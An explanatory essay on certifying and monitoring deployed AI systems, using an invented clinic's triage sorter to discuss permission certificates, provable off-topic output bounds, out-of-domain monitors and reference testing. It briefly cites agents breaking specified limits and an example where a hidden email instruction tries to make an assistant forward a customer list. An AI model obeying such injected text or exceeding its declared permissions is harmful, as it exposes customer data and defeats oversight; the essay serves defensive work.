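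The tasks came from known failures, so 19.2% isn't an estimate of the rate in everyday use. Zhang, Li and colleagues also counted only the violations they had specified for each task, and an agent may have committed others. Even the best rate in the study is far too high for a clinic to connect its calendar to an agent and rely on an instruction not to use it.

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to record and enforce such limits. Its "behaviour certificate" is a file that declares which tools an agent may use, which files it may read or write and which commands it may run. Software loads the file along with the agent and inspects the agent's tool calls and file requests while it runs. In one example, an office assistant can read email and query a customer database. An attacker sends an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the whole customer list. The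 certificate reduces the damage by allowing the assistant only narrow queries.

The clinic's file would need two permissions, one to read a new message and one to write its label. If the IT staff later connected the calendar, the software would block any booking until somebody changed the file. Having to make that change would give the clinic a chance to notice that the system no longer matched its certificate.

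The agent's developer can issue a behaviour certificate, or the organisation using the agent can inspect and sign it, so no independent body is required. In ISO's vocabulary, that makes it a declaration, despite its name. If the clinic's IT staff can both connect the calendar and sign a new file, the check protects only against accidents. The certification body could prevent this by signing the list of permissions itself, as it would the rest of the clinic's record.

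A2AS has four other parts. One attaches codes to prompts so that software can detect tampering. The other three mark outside text with tags, add security instructions and insert the organisation's own rules. These three are weaker because they depend on the model's reasoning, much as a system prompt does. Neelou and colleagues report no measurements of how well any part of A2AS works, but they warn that a badly configured certificate can create a false sense of security. For example, if the clinic's file allowed the sorter to "write to the patient record" when it needed only to write a label, the sorter could alter a prescription without breaking any declared limit.

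Limits on tools don't restrict what content a system handles. The sorter, for example, uses the same two permitted actions on a message about a child as on one about an adult.

### A provable bound on the output

An assistant that answers medical questions in free text can go off topic without using any tools. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) developed VALID, a method that sets an upper limit on the probability of any particular off-topic answer, whatever the user types. They call this "domain certification", although no certification body is involved.

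VALID uses two language models. A large general model, L, writes the answers. A much smaller guide model, G, is trained only on text in the permitted domain. Both models give a probability to each token, which is a word or part of a word, and multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole answer. L(y|x) is the probability that L gives answer y to prompt x, and G(y) is the guide's probability for the same answer. A guide trained only on medical text, for example, gives a recipe or a piece of tax advice a very low probability. G never receives the prompt, so a user can't prompt it directly.

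For each prompt, the system works as follows:

1. L draws an answer y at random, according to its own probabilities.
2. The software counts the tokens in y, N, and calculates log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)).
3. If the result is no more than k × N, where k is a threshold fixed in advance, the user receives y.
4. If the result is higher, the software discards y and L draws again. After T failed draws, the system declines to answer.

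The comparison in steps 2 and 3 is a likelihood-ratio test, a standard statistical method for deciding which of two possible sources produced the data. A high ratio means that L assigns the answer a much higher probability than G does, which suggests that the answer is off topic.

The threshold has to grow with the length of the answer because the gap between the models adds up token by token. In an example from Emde and colleagues, L gives every token a probability of 0.1, while G gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it isn't. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of L's probability to G's is then 1 per token for on-topic answers and about 3.3 for off-topic ones, so a threshold of k = 2 per token separates them at any length.

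The ceiling follows from the test. Let M(y|x) be the probability that the user finally receives y. For this to happen on draw t, the previous t − 1 draws must all fail, L must draw y, and y must pass the test. Adding up the possible draws gives:

M(y|x) = Σ (t = 1 to T) P(the first t − 1 draws fail) × L(y|x) × pass(y, x)

Here pass(y, x) is 1 if y passes and 0 if it fails. If y fails, the whole sum is zero and any ceiling holds. If y passes, the rule in step 3 can be rearranged as:

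L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

The probability that the earlier draws fail can't exceed 1. Each of the T terms is therefore at most 2^(kN) × G(y), which gives the bound:

M(y|x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt x, so the ceiling holds for every prompt, including attacks nobody has invented yet. In the illustration, a ten-token off-topic answer has G(y) = 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰. With k = 2 and a single draw, its ceiling is 2²⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

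Against an ordinary model, an attacker looks for a prompt that makes the forbidden answer as likely as possible. Under VALID, such a prompt also raises the ratio, so the test rejects the answer. The answer can pass only if L was very unlikely to write it in response to the prompt.

Allowing more draws recovers some valid answers but raises the ceiling. If each draw for a given prompt fails with probability φ and the system can make up to T draws, it declines to answer with probability φᵀ and makes (1 − φᵀ) / (1 − φ) draws on average. With φ = 0.15, raising the limit from one draw to three cuts unanswered attempts from 15% to 0.3% and takes only 1.17 draws on average, but it triples the ceiling.

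### The price of a certificate

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions. For the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters. They trained the guide, which had 184 million parameters, on roughly 200,000 medical questions and answers from the PubMedQA collection, and then on L's own answers to PubMedQA questions. General-knowledge questions and answers were the out-of-domain examples.

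To certify the system at a level ε, the engineer chooses k so that no answer in the out-of-domain test set has a ceiling above ε. With a single draw, the medical system reached ε = 10⁻⁵ while wrongly rejecting about 15% of valid answers. The out-of-domain answer with the highest ceiling determines this rejection rate, and most had far lower ceilings. When the threshold was loose enough to reject only 10% of valid answers, 95% of out-of-domain answers in all three subjects had ceilings below 10⁻¹⁰.

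Without VALID, the medical model answered 73.4% of PubMedQA's test questions correctly. When Emde and colleagues gave credit only where the model was right and the reference answer also passed VALID's test, the score fell to 66.7% at ε = 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

Whether 10⁻⁵ is low enough depends on traffic. At ten requests a second, 10⁻⁵ would in the worst case allow a particular forbidden answer about once every three hours. Emde and colleagues suggest about 10⁻⁹ for a service with that much traffic if it can tolerate one such answer a year. At a clinic with 200 messages a day, the worst case would be about one every 500 days, so 10⁻⁵ might be enough there.

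This arithmetic applies to one exact answer, but an off-topic reply can be worded in an enormous number of ways. The chance of receiving any one of them is the sum of their separate chances. If a million wordings each had a ceiling of 10⁻⁵, the ceilings would add up to 10, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the total. Their certificate also rests on a finite list of out-of-domain answers. The formula gives a ceiling for any other answer, but nobody has checked that this ceiling is below ε.

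The bound doesn't guarantee that an answer within the domain is correct. A guide trained only to model medical prose may accept a wrong dose if the answer is fluently written. The guide also can't detect whether an answer fits the question. A tax assistant's guide would accept "Once a year" as a reply to a question about tax returns, and would accept the same words if the user had asked how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject in its answers, so that the word "shower" appears in the text the guide evaluates.

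### A better guide model

The follow-up paper, *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), keeps the test and the bound but changes the guide. A model trained from scratch on a narrow subject has a poor grasp of language. The paper's method, PRISM, starts with Llama-3.2-1B, which is already trained on general text, and trains it further on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 non-medical ones. Unlike VALID's guide, PRISM's guide is trained on examples of what to reject.

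Two of the four training methods worked well. PRISM-GA teaches the guide to give medical answers a higher probability and non-medical answers a lower one. PRISM-BC turns the guide into a classifier that scores each answer. The derivation above still works with a score, because it only requires G(y) to be a positive number that depends on the answer and not on the prompt.

| Method | PubMedQA score at ε = 10⁻⁵ | PubMedQA score at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
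|---|---|---|
| VALID | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The same model scored 72.5% without a certificate, so PRISM-BC barely lowered the score. VALID did much worse here than in the original study, where it scored 66.7% at 10⁻⁵. The out-of-domain examples may explain part of the difference. Zhang, Qian and colleagues used a more varied collection that included real chatbot conversations, and one awkward answer is enough to force a stricter threshold. A figure such as 10⁻⁵ therefore means little unless the certificate also identifies the list of answers it is based on.

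PRISM-BC also did better than VALID on 100 mathematics problems written up as medical stories. It rejected all of them without rejecting any valid medical answers, while VALID let 14 through and rejected 17% of the valid answers. In a harder test, Zhang, Qian and colleagues reversed correct medical answers and had a model write convincing explanations for the false ones. PRISM-BC did best again, but it scored only 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result. VALID scored 0.64, below the 0.72 of a Llama guide with no extra training. Even the best of these guides is an unreliable check on whether a medical answer is true.

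PRISM also evaluates the answer without the prompt, so neither method works for the clinic's sorter. Ordinary code can already restrict the sorter's output to the three labels, but all three are permitted even when the message is about a child, so the clinic has to check the incoming message.

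## Detecting single inputs from outside the domain

A runtime monitor is a program that checks each input while the system is in use and either accepts it or raises an alarm. Most published monitors measure how unfamiliar an input is to the model. But the clinic needs to find messages that its certificate doesn't cover, and many of those will look familiar.

### The certified domain and the learned region

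*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the operating domain from the part of it that a model has learned. Its example is a traffic-sign reader for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may never learn the sign if it appears in only a few training images. Training can also leave gaps, so the model may miss a sign that the data covered.

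In their diagram, the learned region lies inside the operating domain. That is reasonable for a sign reader, but a general-purpose language model has learned far more than any certificate covers. The message about a child's fever is therefore well inside its learned region.

Even the training data for a single-purpose model can include inputs from outside its domain. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked a public set of 12,212 training images for a system that finds runways. Only 64% of the images met the operating conditions, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

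An alarm about an unfamiliar input is therefore weak evidence of out-of-domain use. Hodge and colleagues point out that a system may handle an unfamiliar input safely, so the alarm is also weak evidence of a wrong answer. The input is still a concern because nobody has tested the system on anything like it.

### Scores based on confidence and distance

A monitor's detection rate is the share of out-of-domain inputs that set off an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of valid inputs that do. Most monitors give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, and a stricter threshold raises both rates. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a random out-of-domain input is scored as more unusual than a random valid one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

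The simplest score is the model's confidence. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the raw scores that the clinic's sorter gives to its three labels. The usual formula turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

The monitor raises an alarm if the largest probability is below a threshold such as 0.6. The energy score uses only the bottom half of the fraction:

E = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

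A higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 give the first label a probability of 79% and an energy of −2.2. Raw scores of 10, 8 and 8 give the same 79%, but the energy is −10.2, so this monitor treats the second input as more familiar.

Distance scores use the model's internal activity instead. The monitor takes a list of numbers, e(x), from a late layer of the model and measures how far it is from the average for each label, μ_c. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

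D(x) = min over labels c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ describes how the training examples spread around their averages. Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the examples hardly vary.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that neither confidence nor distance measures whether an input comes from outside the domain. Low confidence means that the model rates two or more labels as similarly likely. A message on the border between "soon" and "routine" gets low confidence even though it is within the domain, while a parent's message, which is outside it, may be labelled "routine" with high confidence. Distance fails when the model didn't need to learn the features that distinguish outside inputs. An image model trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had little reason to learn what separates a cat from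 a dog, and the distance score detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54.

A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another had the same weakness. It was right 96.3% of the time on its own kind of data. With a threshold that accepted 95% of examples from inside the domain, confidence-type scores also accepted over 95% of the examples from one outside dataset and over 92% from another. Accepting the first dataset may do no harm, because it poses the same task with different sentences, but accepting the second is more worrying.

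A monitor can do better if it learns from examples of what to reject. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, trained a small classifier on the internal activity of a Llama 2 model, at the layer where valid and foreign text were easiest to separate. They compared its AUROC with those of the standard scores:

| Score | Film reviews against unrelated text | Banking questions, in scope against out of scope |
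|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Energy | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Trained classifier | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The classifier may score lower than 0.96 in practice. In another test, on banking questions, a classifier of the same kind scored 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Li, Wang and colleagues warn that the method depends on how well the out-of-domain examples used in development represent the ones that arrive later.

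The most relevant result for the clinic comes from a test on 500 banking questions that a language model had reworded without changing their purpose. At a threshold meant to reject about 5% of valid questions, the distance score rejected all the reworded questions but only 18% of the out-of-scope ones. A monitor like this would stop messages from patients who write unusually and let most parents' messages through.

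*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* also warns that false alarms may fall unevenly on different groups of users. At the clinic, they might fall mostly on patients who learned English as adults. The paper's monitor is trained on valid text alone. It separated newsgroup posts from film reviews with an AUROC of 0.98, but with the smaller of two models it scored only 0.74 on short requests to an assistant covering 150 narrow subjects. Some of its other mistakes are debatable. When trained on business news, for example, it accepted technology articles that were mostly about company earnings.

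### Setting the threshold

One way to set a threshold is to put aside n valid messages and score them in advance. If k of them score at least as strangely as the new message, the new message gets the value:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

If 99 valid messages are set aside and two of them score at least as strange as the new message, p is 3/100. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever p is below 0.05, valid messages set off an alarm no more than 5% of the time. This holds for any score, but only while new valid messages resemble the ones set aside, and a flu epidemic could make them differ within a week. The guarantee also doesn't cover the detection rate, so a useless score would stay within the 5% limit but miss almost every message from outside the domain.

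Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, used this method on two medical language models, one for eye disease and one for mental health. They scored each question by switching off the most active units in a layer, a few at a time, until the answer's meaning changed. They expected familiar questions to require switching off more units. Combining results from three layers gave AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.96 on questions from other areas of medicine.

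The method is slow because it needs many extra answers for each question. It may also respond partly to the question's format. Among the questions whose answers changed most easily, 41% were multiple choice, compared with 10% of those whose answers were hardest to change. One of the two main collections from outside the domain consisted entirely of multiple-choice questions, and the monitor did better on that one.

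### Checking conditions and topics directly

A monitor can also check the certificate's conditions directly. For the clinic, it would look up the account holder's age, identify the language and confirm that the message came through the website. Engineers can verify these rules much as they verify other software, and a nurse can see which rule a message broke. But the rules can't show whose fever a message describes, so the clinic also needs a topic filter.

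Among the best published results are those in *Agentic Clustering* (2026), where a language model sorted requests to a general assistant and could mark them as out of scope. It caught 891 of 1,000 out-of-scope requests (89.1%) and wrongly rejected 96 of 4,500 valid ones (2.1%). Many of the out-of-scope requests were close to permitted ones. For example, the model filed a question about a credit card's cashback rate under questions about the customer's cashback balance. The test data also had errors. One request for a weather forecast was labeled out of scope although weather was among the assistant's subjects.

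Other classifiers do much worse. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four language models on 2,909 documents that belonged to none of sixteen categories. The share they rejected ranged from 3.1% to 64.2%, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt. One topic classifier's success therefore doesn't show that a similar one will work.

A model can reject more inputs from outside the domain if "out of scope" is one of its possible answers. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) first used a confidence threshold that kept errors on accepted in-scope requests near 5%. With that threshold, one hosted model accepted 31% of out-of-scope requests. After the testers added "out of scope" to the possible answers and reset the threshold, the share fell to 19.5%, and the model still handled 92.5% of valid requests. The share for Qwen3.6-27B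 fell from 16.5% to 3.5%. The clinic's sorter has no such answer, only three urgency labels.

Li, Lu and colleagues found a limit to this approach when a model has to learn the extra category from examples. They trained an image model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The model put bottles and cans in the extra category but had trouble with hamsters and mice. The clinic is in a better position than most, because its certificate lists the main exclusions and clinicians can collect or write hundreds of messages about children.

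An unfamiliarity score could run alongside the classifier to help detect kinds of message that nobody listed. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested a similar pairing on unsafe conversations. Classifiers trained to recognise unsafe behaviour often missed kinds absent from their training data, and adding an unfamiliarity score improved detection.

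### Three monitors for landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues measured the effect of combining several monitors. They trained a small image model on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They used a strict standard that counted a result as wrong if the model missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there or outlined it too inaccurately. The model was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

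Three monitors examined each image in turn:

1. The first checked operating conditions. It compared the aircraft's position and angles with fixed limits, such as a distance of at most three nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees.
2. The second looked for unfamiliar images. It measured brightness, colour saturation, visual disorder and the amount of edges, and rejected an image if any of these was extreme by the standards of the training images.
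3. The third looked for signs of failure inside the model. During setup, it recorded the model's internal activity on objects that the model had detected correctly and drew numerical boundaries around those values. It then rejected images that produced activity outside the boundaries.

The percentages below are shares of all the test images.

| Monitor | Wrong results stopped | Wrong results let through | Correct results rejected |
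|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Signs of failure | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors stopped nearly half the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. The model was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, which is not much better than its 20.2% error rate on all images. The first two monitors were hardly more useful for finding errors than rejecting images at random. The model was wrong on 22% of the images the first monitor rejected, 21% of those the second rejected, and 38% of those the third rejected.

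However, this comparison is unfair to the first monitor. An image taken five miles from the runway is outside the operating domain, so a certified system should reject it even if the model finds the runway. In the table, that rejection counts against the monitor. Someone enforcing a certificate should instead count the out-of-domain images the monitor stopped, whether or not the model found the runway in them.

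In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the images with blur, fog, noise or extra brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The second monitor stopped all these errors by rejecting every image, while the third stopped only about one in 17. But with a medium amount of one kind of blur, the second monitor stopped only about one error in six. The first monitor couldn't have detected any of these changes, because the aircraft's position was unchanged. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

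### Why most alarms may be false

The value of an alarm also depends on how often out-of-domain messages arrive. Suppose a larger clinic receives 1,000 messages a day, and 2% of them are outside the domain. Its monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

- 20 out-of-domain messages × 0.95 = 19 true alarms
- 980 valid messages × 0.05 = 49 false alarms

Of the 68 alarms, 19 (28%) are true. Perfect detection would add one true alarm a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would help the nurses much more, because it would leave about ten false alarms and make two in three alarms true. The one message the monitor misses each day still matters, since it gets an urgency label like any other.

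Bedside monitors in hospitals have the same problem with false alarms. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, studied 5,037 intensive-care alarms for a dangerous heart rhythm, 71% of which were false. Their program keeps each alarm, silences it or refers it for review, and they set a limit on the share of silenced alarms that are real.

That share can be misleading. In one set of tests with a 10% limit, 6.8% of the silenced alarms were true, but these made up 16% of all the true alarms. The same could happen if the larger clinic added a second program to silence false alarms. If the program silenced 50 of the 68 alarms and three of those were true, 94% of its decisions to silence an alarm would be correct, but it would still lose three of the 19 true alarms.

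### What happens after an alarm

After an alarm, a system can abstain (give no answer), hand the case to a person, or fall back on a simpler and safer procedure. The clinic's record combines the first two by requiring the sorter to leave the message unsorted and send it to a nurse.

*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a working version for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. A small language-model check filters out sales pitches and job applications before the main system searches its documents. If a question passes this check but the documents don't cover it, the system tells the user this and directs them to other resources or to a person.

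A less careful design produces an answer even when the input is outside the domain. The prompt in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tells the model to label any message without usable clinical content "schedule-visit" and to set a separate mark for insufficient information. If the clinic's software displayed only the label, a supplier's invoice would appear as a message from a patient who needs an appointment. When the clinic's monitor raises an alarm, the nurse should see the reason and no urgency label.

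A handover also needs a time limit. If unsorted messages go to the bottom of the list, the child with a fever waits behind every repeat prescription. The clinic could put unsorted messages next to the urgent ones, but nurses would then read 49 ordinary messages early. Checking all 68 alarms at a minute each would take a little over an hour a day. A clinic might accept that, but a pilot has seconds to take over and can't do so for 41% of the images.

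The fallback is for days when handing over single messages no longer works, perhaps because the monitor has crashed or is rejecting half the messages. The clinic could then switch the sorter off and have nurses read everything in order of arrival. The clinic should plan for this beforehand, since the nurses may be used to a sorted list.

### What a log of alarms can show

If the monitor records each alarm's time, source and reason, the log shows how people use the system. A periodic test of reference accuracy can't show this, because its messages all come from inside the domain. The test score would be the same whether the clinic sent the sorter no children's messages or fifty a day. The log might show that most alarms come from one receptionist's account, or that they began the day the website dropped its question about whose health the message concerns. Hodge and colleagues recommend watching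 for both sudden and slow changes, and detecting a slow change requires more than one alarm.

The log also gives an estimate of out-of-domain use, even though most alarms are false. If the clinic knows its monitor's two rates, it can subtract the false alarms it would expect anyway:

(alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 2%

One day's count is too noisy for this, but 20,000 messages would give the share to within about 0.4 percentage points.

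Li, Wang and colleagues offer a running test for whether alarms have become too frequent. The test keeps a score that starts at 1. If the normal alarm rate is at most 5% and the clinic wants to notice a rise to 7%, the test multiplies the score by 0.07/0.05 = 1.4 after each alarm and by 0.93/0.95 ≈ 0.98 after each accepted message. As long as the alarm rate stays at or below 5%, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the clinic keeps watching.

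A day with 68 alarms multiplies the total by about 21, so it would pass 100 on the second day. An ordinary day with 50 alarms divides it by about 30. After a month of ordinary days, the test would therefore need more than another month to detect a new pattern, so the clinic should restart it regularly, perhaps every week. Each restart brings its own 1% chance of a false result. The clinic must also choose the 7% carefully in advance, because in a test set to look for a rise to 10%, the total would shrink even on days with 68 alarms.

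A high total shows only that alarms have become more frequent. The cause could be parents' messages or a flu epidemic that has changed what adults write about, so somebody has to read a sample of the messages before drawing a conclusion. Li, Wang and colleagues tried the test on stored data in shuffled order, so its behaviour on live traffic is unknown.

The clinic also can't tell from the alarms alone which messages the monitor missed. If the monitor misses almost every message about a child, the log will look normal however many arrive. The clinic can find these cases with little extra work, since a nurse already reads every message and can mark the ones the monitor should have stopped.

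## Testing a deployed system with reference prompts

The nurses' marks show only which messages got past the monitor. To check whether the sorter still handles adult patients' messages as well as it did when the certification body tested it, a tester can send the running system messages with known answers and count the correct labels.

American medical laboratories already work under a similar rule, called proficiency testing. An approved outside programme sends a laboratory samples to analyse, and the programme already knows the correct results. About 36,000 laboratories had to take part in January 2020, according to the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022). For tests of the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and related diseases, the federal rules in the eCFR treat a score below 80% as unsatisfactory. A laboratory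 that doesn't take part normally scores zero.

### Building the reference set

*Powering LLM Regulation through Data* (Pasfield, 2025) makes the closest proposal for language models, which is to certify each product on a dataset built for its use. This is an alternative to regulating models by the computing power behind them, which the paper compares to checking a drug's ingredients but never the drug. Experts write prompts for the product's use, agree on the right response to each and draw up a scoring guide. The certifying authority then sets a pass mark, publishes some of the prompts so that companies know what to expect, and keeps the rest secret. Experts keep revising the secret set, partly to stop it from leaking into training data. They mark the first submissions themselves, and later a language model could do most of the marking while people check its work.

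Pasfield admits that such datasets would take a lot of labour, and the proposal doesn't cover how many prompts a test needs. It also relies on expert-written prompts, which may differ from what patients write. A clinician might write "productive cough, three days, no fever", while a patient might write four paragraphs and mention chest pain only in the last. The examples should come from the domain itself, as Schweighofer and colleagues required for certification tests. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, on the British government's website, likewise calls for test data that represent the intended patients and are independent of the training data.

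For the clinic, the certification body could build the set as follows:

1. It draws messages at random from the past year, 200 from each urgency level that the nurses recorded, and replaces any that fall outside the domain.
2. It removes names and other identifying details and checks that the provider didn't train the model on any of the messages.
3. Two clinicians label each message separately, using the clinic's triage guide and without seeing the sorter's label. A third settles disagreements, and the record shows where they occurred.
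4. The certification body keeps the set secret and replaces part of it after each test.

As with the painted metal parts, drawing the same number of messages from each level (stratifying the sample) keeps the most common level from dominating the result. Smaller groups need enough messages too. If the set has only 20 messages from patients over 80 and the sorter gets 18 right, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be from 68% to 99%.

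A computer can also generate prompts, and *Lumos* (2025) presents a way to specify such tests. In its medical example, a program picks a drug at random from a medical database and asks which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for patients who have another. It generates 1,000 questions and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy. Each test can use new questions, and the database supplies the answers. This works for facts in a database, but no database records how urgent a message written in a patient's own words is.

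### What a score on 200 prompts shows

The clinic's certificate required at least 188 correct labels out of 200 at each urgency level, or 94%. Suppose the tester later checks one level with 200 new messages and raises a flag if the score is below 90%, meaning fewer than 180 correct labels. If the sorter's true accuracy is p and its errors are independent, the chance of a flag is:

P(flag) = Σ (k = 0 to 179) C(200, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

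C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages from 200. The table gives the results, along with those for a test of 100 messages with the same 90% limit.

| True accuracy | Chance of a flag, 100 messages | Chance of a flag, 200 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| 92% | 18% | 12% |
| 90% | 42% | 44% |
| 85% | 90% | 97.5% |

A test with 200 messages wrongly flags a sorter that is still 94% accurate about one time in 100, and almost always flags one that has dropped to 85%. Smaller declines are much harder to detect, and the test misses a drop to 90% more than half the time. Testing all three levels raises the chance of at least one false flag to 2.8%, and repeating the tests over a year raises it further.

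The 94% is an estimate, and a score of 188 out of 200 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 90% to 97%. A sorter with a true accuracy of 92% would have had an 18% chance of scoring 188 or more in the original test. It would then be flagged in 12% of later tests without having changed.

These figures assume new messages each time. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, estimates "generalized accuracy", or accuracy on the wider population of questions that a test represents. This may differ from accuracy on the test questions themselves, and ExecutiveGov reports that NIST advises calculating the two differently.

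If the tester reuses the same 200 messages, an unchanged sorter should give almost the same labels as before, but hosted models aren't perfectly repeatable. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to the same models more than once. The result changed on a median of 2.8% of questions with one scoring method and 25% with another, which measured how similar each answer was to a reference answer. The clinic's tester should therefore run the set several times at the start to learn how much the labels normally vary.

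For repeated messages, McNemar's test is better than comparing totals because it uses only the messages whose result changed. Suppose the score drops from 188 to 180, just high enough to avoid a flag. If nine labels went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, the decline is probably real. Random variation would be equally likely to change a label in either direction, so it would produce nine or more losses out of ten changes only 1.1% of the time. If 15 labels went from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right, the total would also be 180, but chance would produce 15 or more losses out of 22 changes 6.7% of the time.

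### Why fixed prompts can't reveal a new use

Reference accuracy doesn't depend on the messages patients send. Suppose parents' messages grow to a fifth of the clinic's traffic, and the sorter gets 70% of them right. Its accuracy on real messages is then 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 70% = 89.2%, but its reference accuracy is still 94%.

According to *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026), monitoring methods make the same distinction between changes in a model's performance and changes in its inputs. A fixed test set holds the inputs constant, so it can detect only changes in performance.

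*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) shows how much a system's performance can differ from its results on reference data. Its language model classified Telegram posts by how widely people forwarded them. On later posts, the model's accuracy fell from 70% to 59% within five months. In a separate test, deliberate attacks on the running system almost always succeeded, but the certificate for its predictions, which rested only on clean reference data, hardly changed.

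Fixed prompts are good at revealing changes in a system, and such changes are common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 hosted models from ten companies every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of them. Only the companies could confirm the changes, and two declined to give details, though one said it made changes regularly. System prompts can change too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates altered the system prompt of the chatbot Grok.

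A new use can also lower the reference score indirectly. If the clinic rewrites the sorter's instructions to suit children's messages, the sorter may get worse at adults' messages. But if a receptionist just forwards parents' messages, the system doesn't change, and neither does its expected reference score. Any scheme that relies on reference accuracy alone to detect out-of-domain use would miss this ordinary case.

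### Three ways to examine the traffic

To detect a new use, the clinic can label a sample of live messages, add prompts about children to the test, or run a topic classifier on all incoming messages. Each method detects different changes:

| Change | Fixed prompts from the domain | Labelled live sample | Prompts about children | Topic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host swaps in a worse model | Yes | Yes, with enough labels | Possibly | No |
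| Parents start using the sorter | No | Yes | No | Yes, roughly |
| The sorter would label a child's message instead of leaving it for a nurse | No | Only after such messages arrive | Yes, in advance | No |

**Labelling live messages** is the most informative method because it measures both who uses the system and how well the system serves them. Its main drawback is the expert time it requires. A random sample can also miss rare uses. If 2% of messages concern children, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none.

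The clinic can estimate the share of out-of-domain messages more accurately by sampling more heavily where they are likely. At the larger clinic from the discussion of monitors, 68 of every 1,000 messages set off an alarm. Nineteen of these are outside the domain, as is one of the 932 that don't set one off. If a clinician labels 50 messages with alarms and 50 without, then weights the two results by 6.8% and 93.2%, the estimated share would typically be off by about 0.6 percentage points. With 100 messages drawn at random, the typical error would be 1.4 points, and it would take about 530 random messages to match the weighted sample's accuracy.

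Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combines stratified sampling with importance sampling. Within each group, the method is more likely to select messages that a rough predictor marks as probable errors, and gives those messages less weight in the estimate to compensate. Marsigli proves that under mild conditions the estimate is unbiased and more precise than with either technique alone, although a very poor predictor can reduce the gain.

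At the invented clinic, labelling messages takes little extra work because a nurse already reads every one. For the sampled messages, the software should hide the sorter's label until the nurse has recorded an urgency level, since seeing it first could influence the nurse's judgement.

A language model judge could also do some of the labelling. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to estimate how often the judge catches wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. It then allows for both rates when testing whether a system fails too often. But the human labels have to come from the same kind of messages that the judge will label. If the clinic calibrates a judge on adults' messages, the estimated error rates may not hold for children's.

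Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how well a judge's calibration carries over to a new subject. Their judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 are correct. Afrin and Shihab adjusted each judge's probabilities using labelled answers from one subject, such as mathematics, then applied the same adjustment to another, such as summaries. They did this 1,176 times, with 13 judges, eight subjects and answers from two small models.

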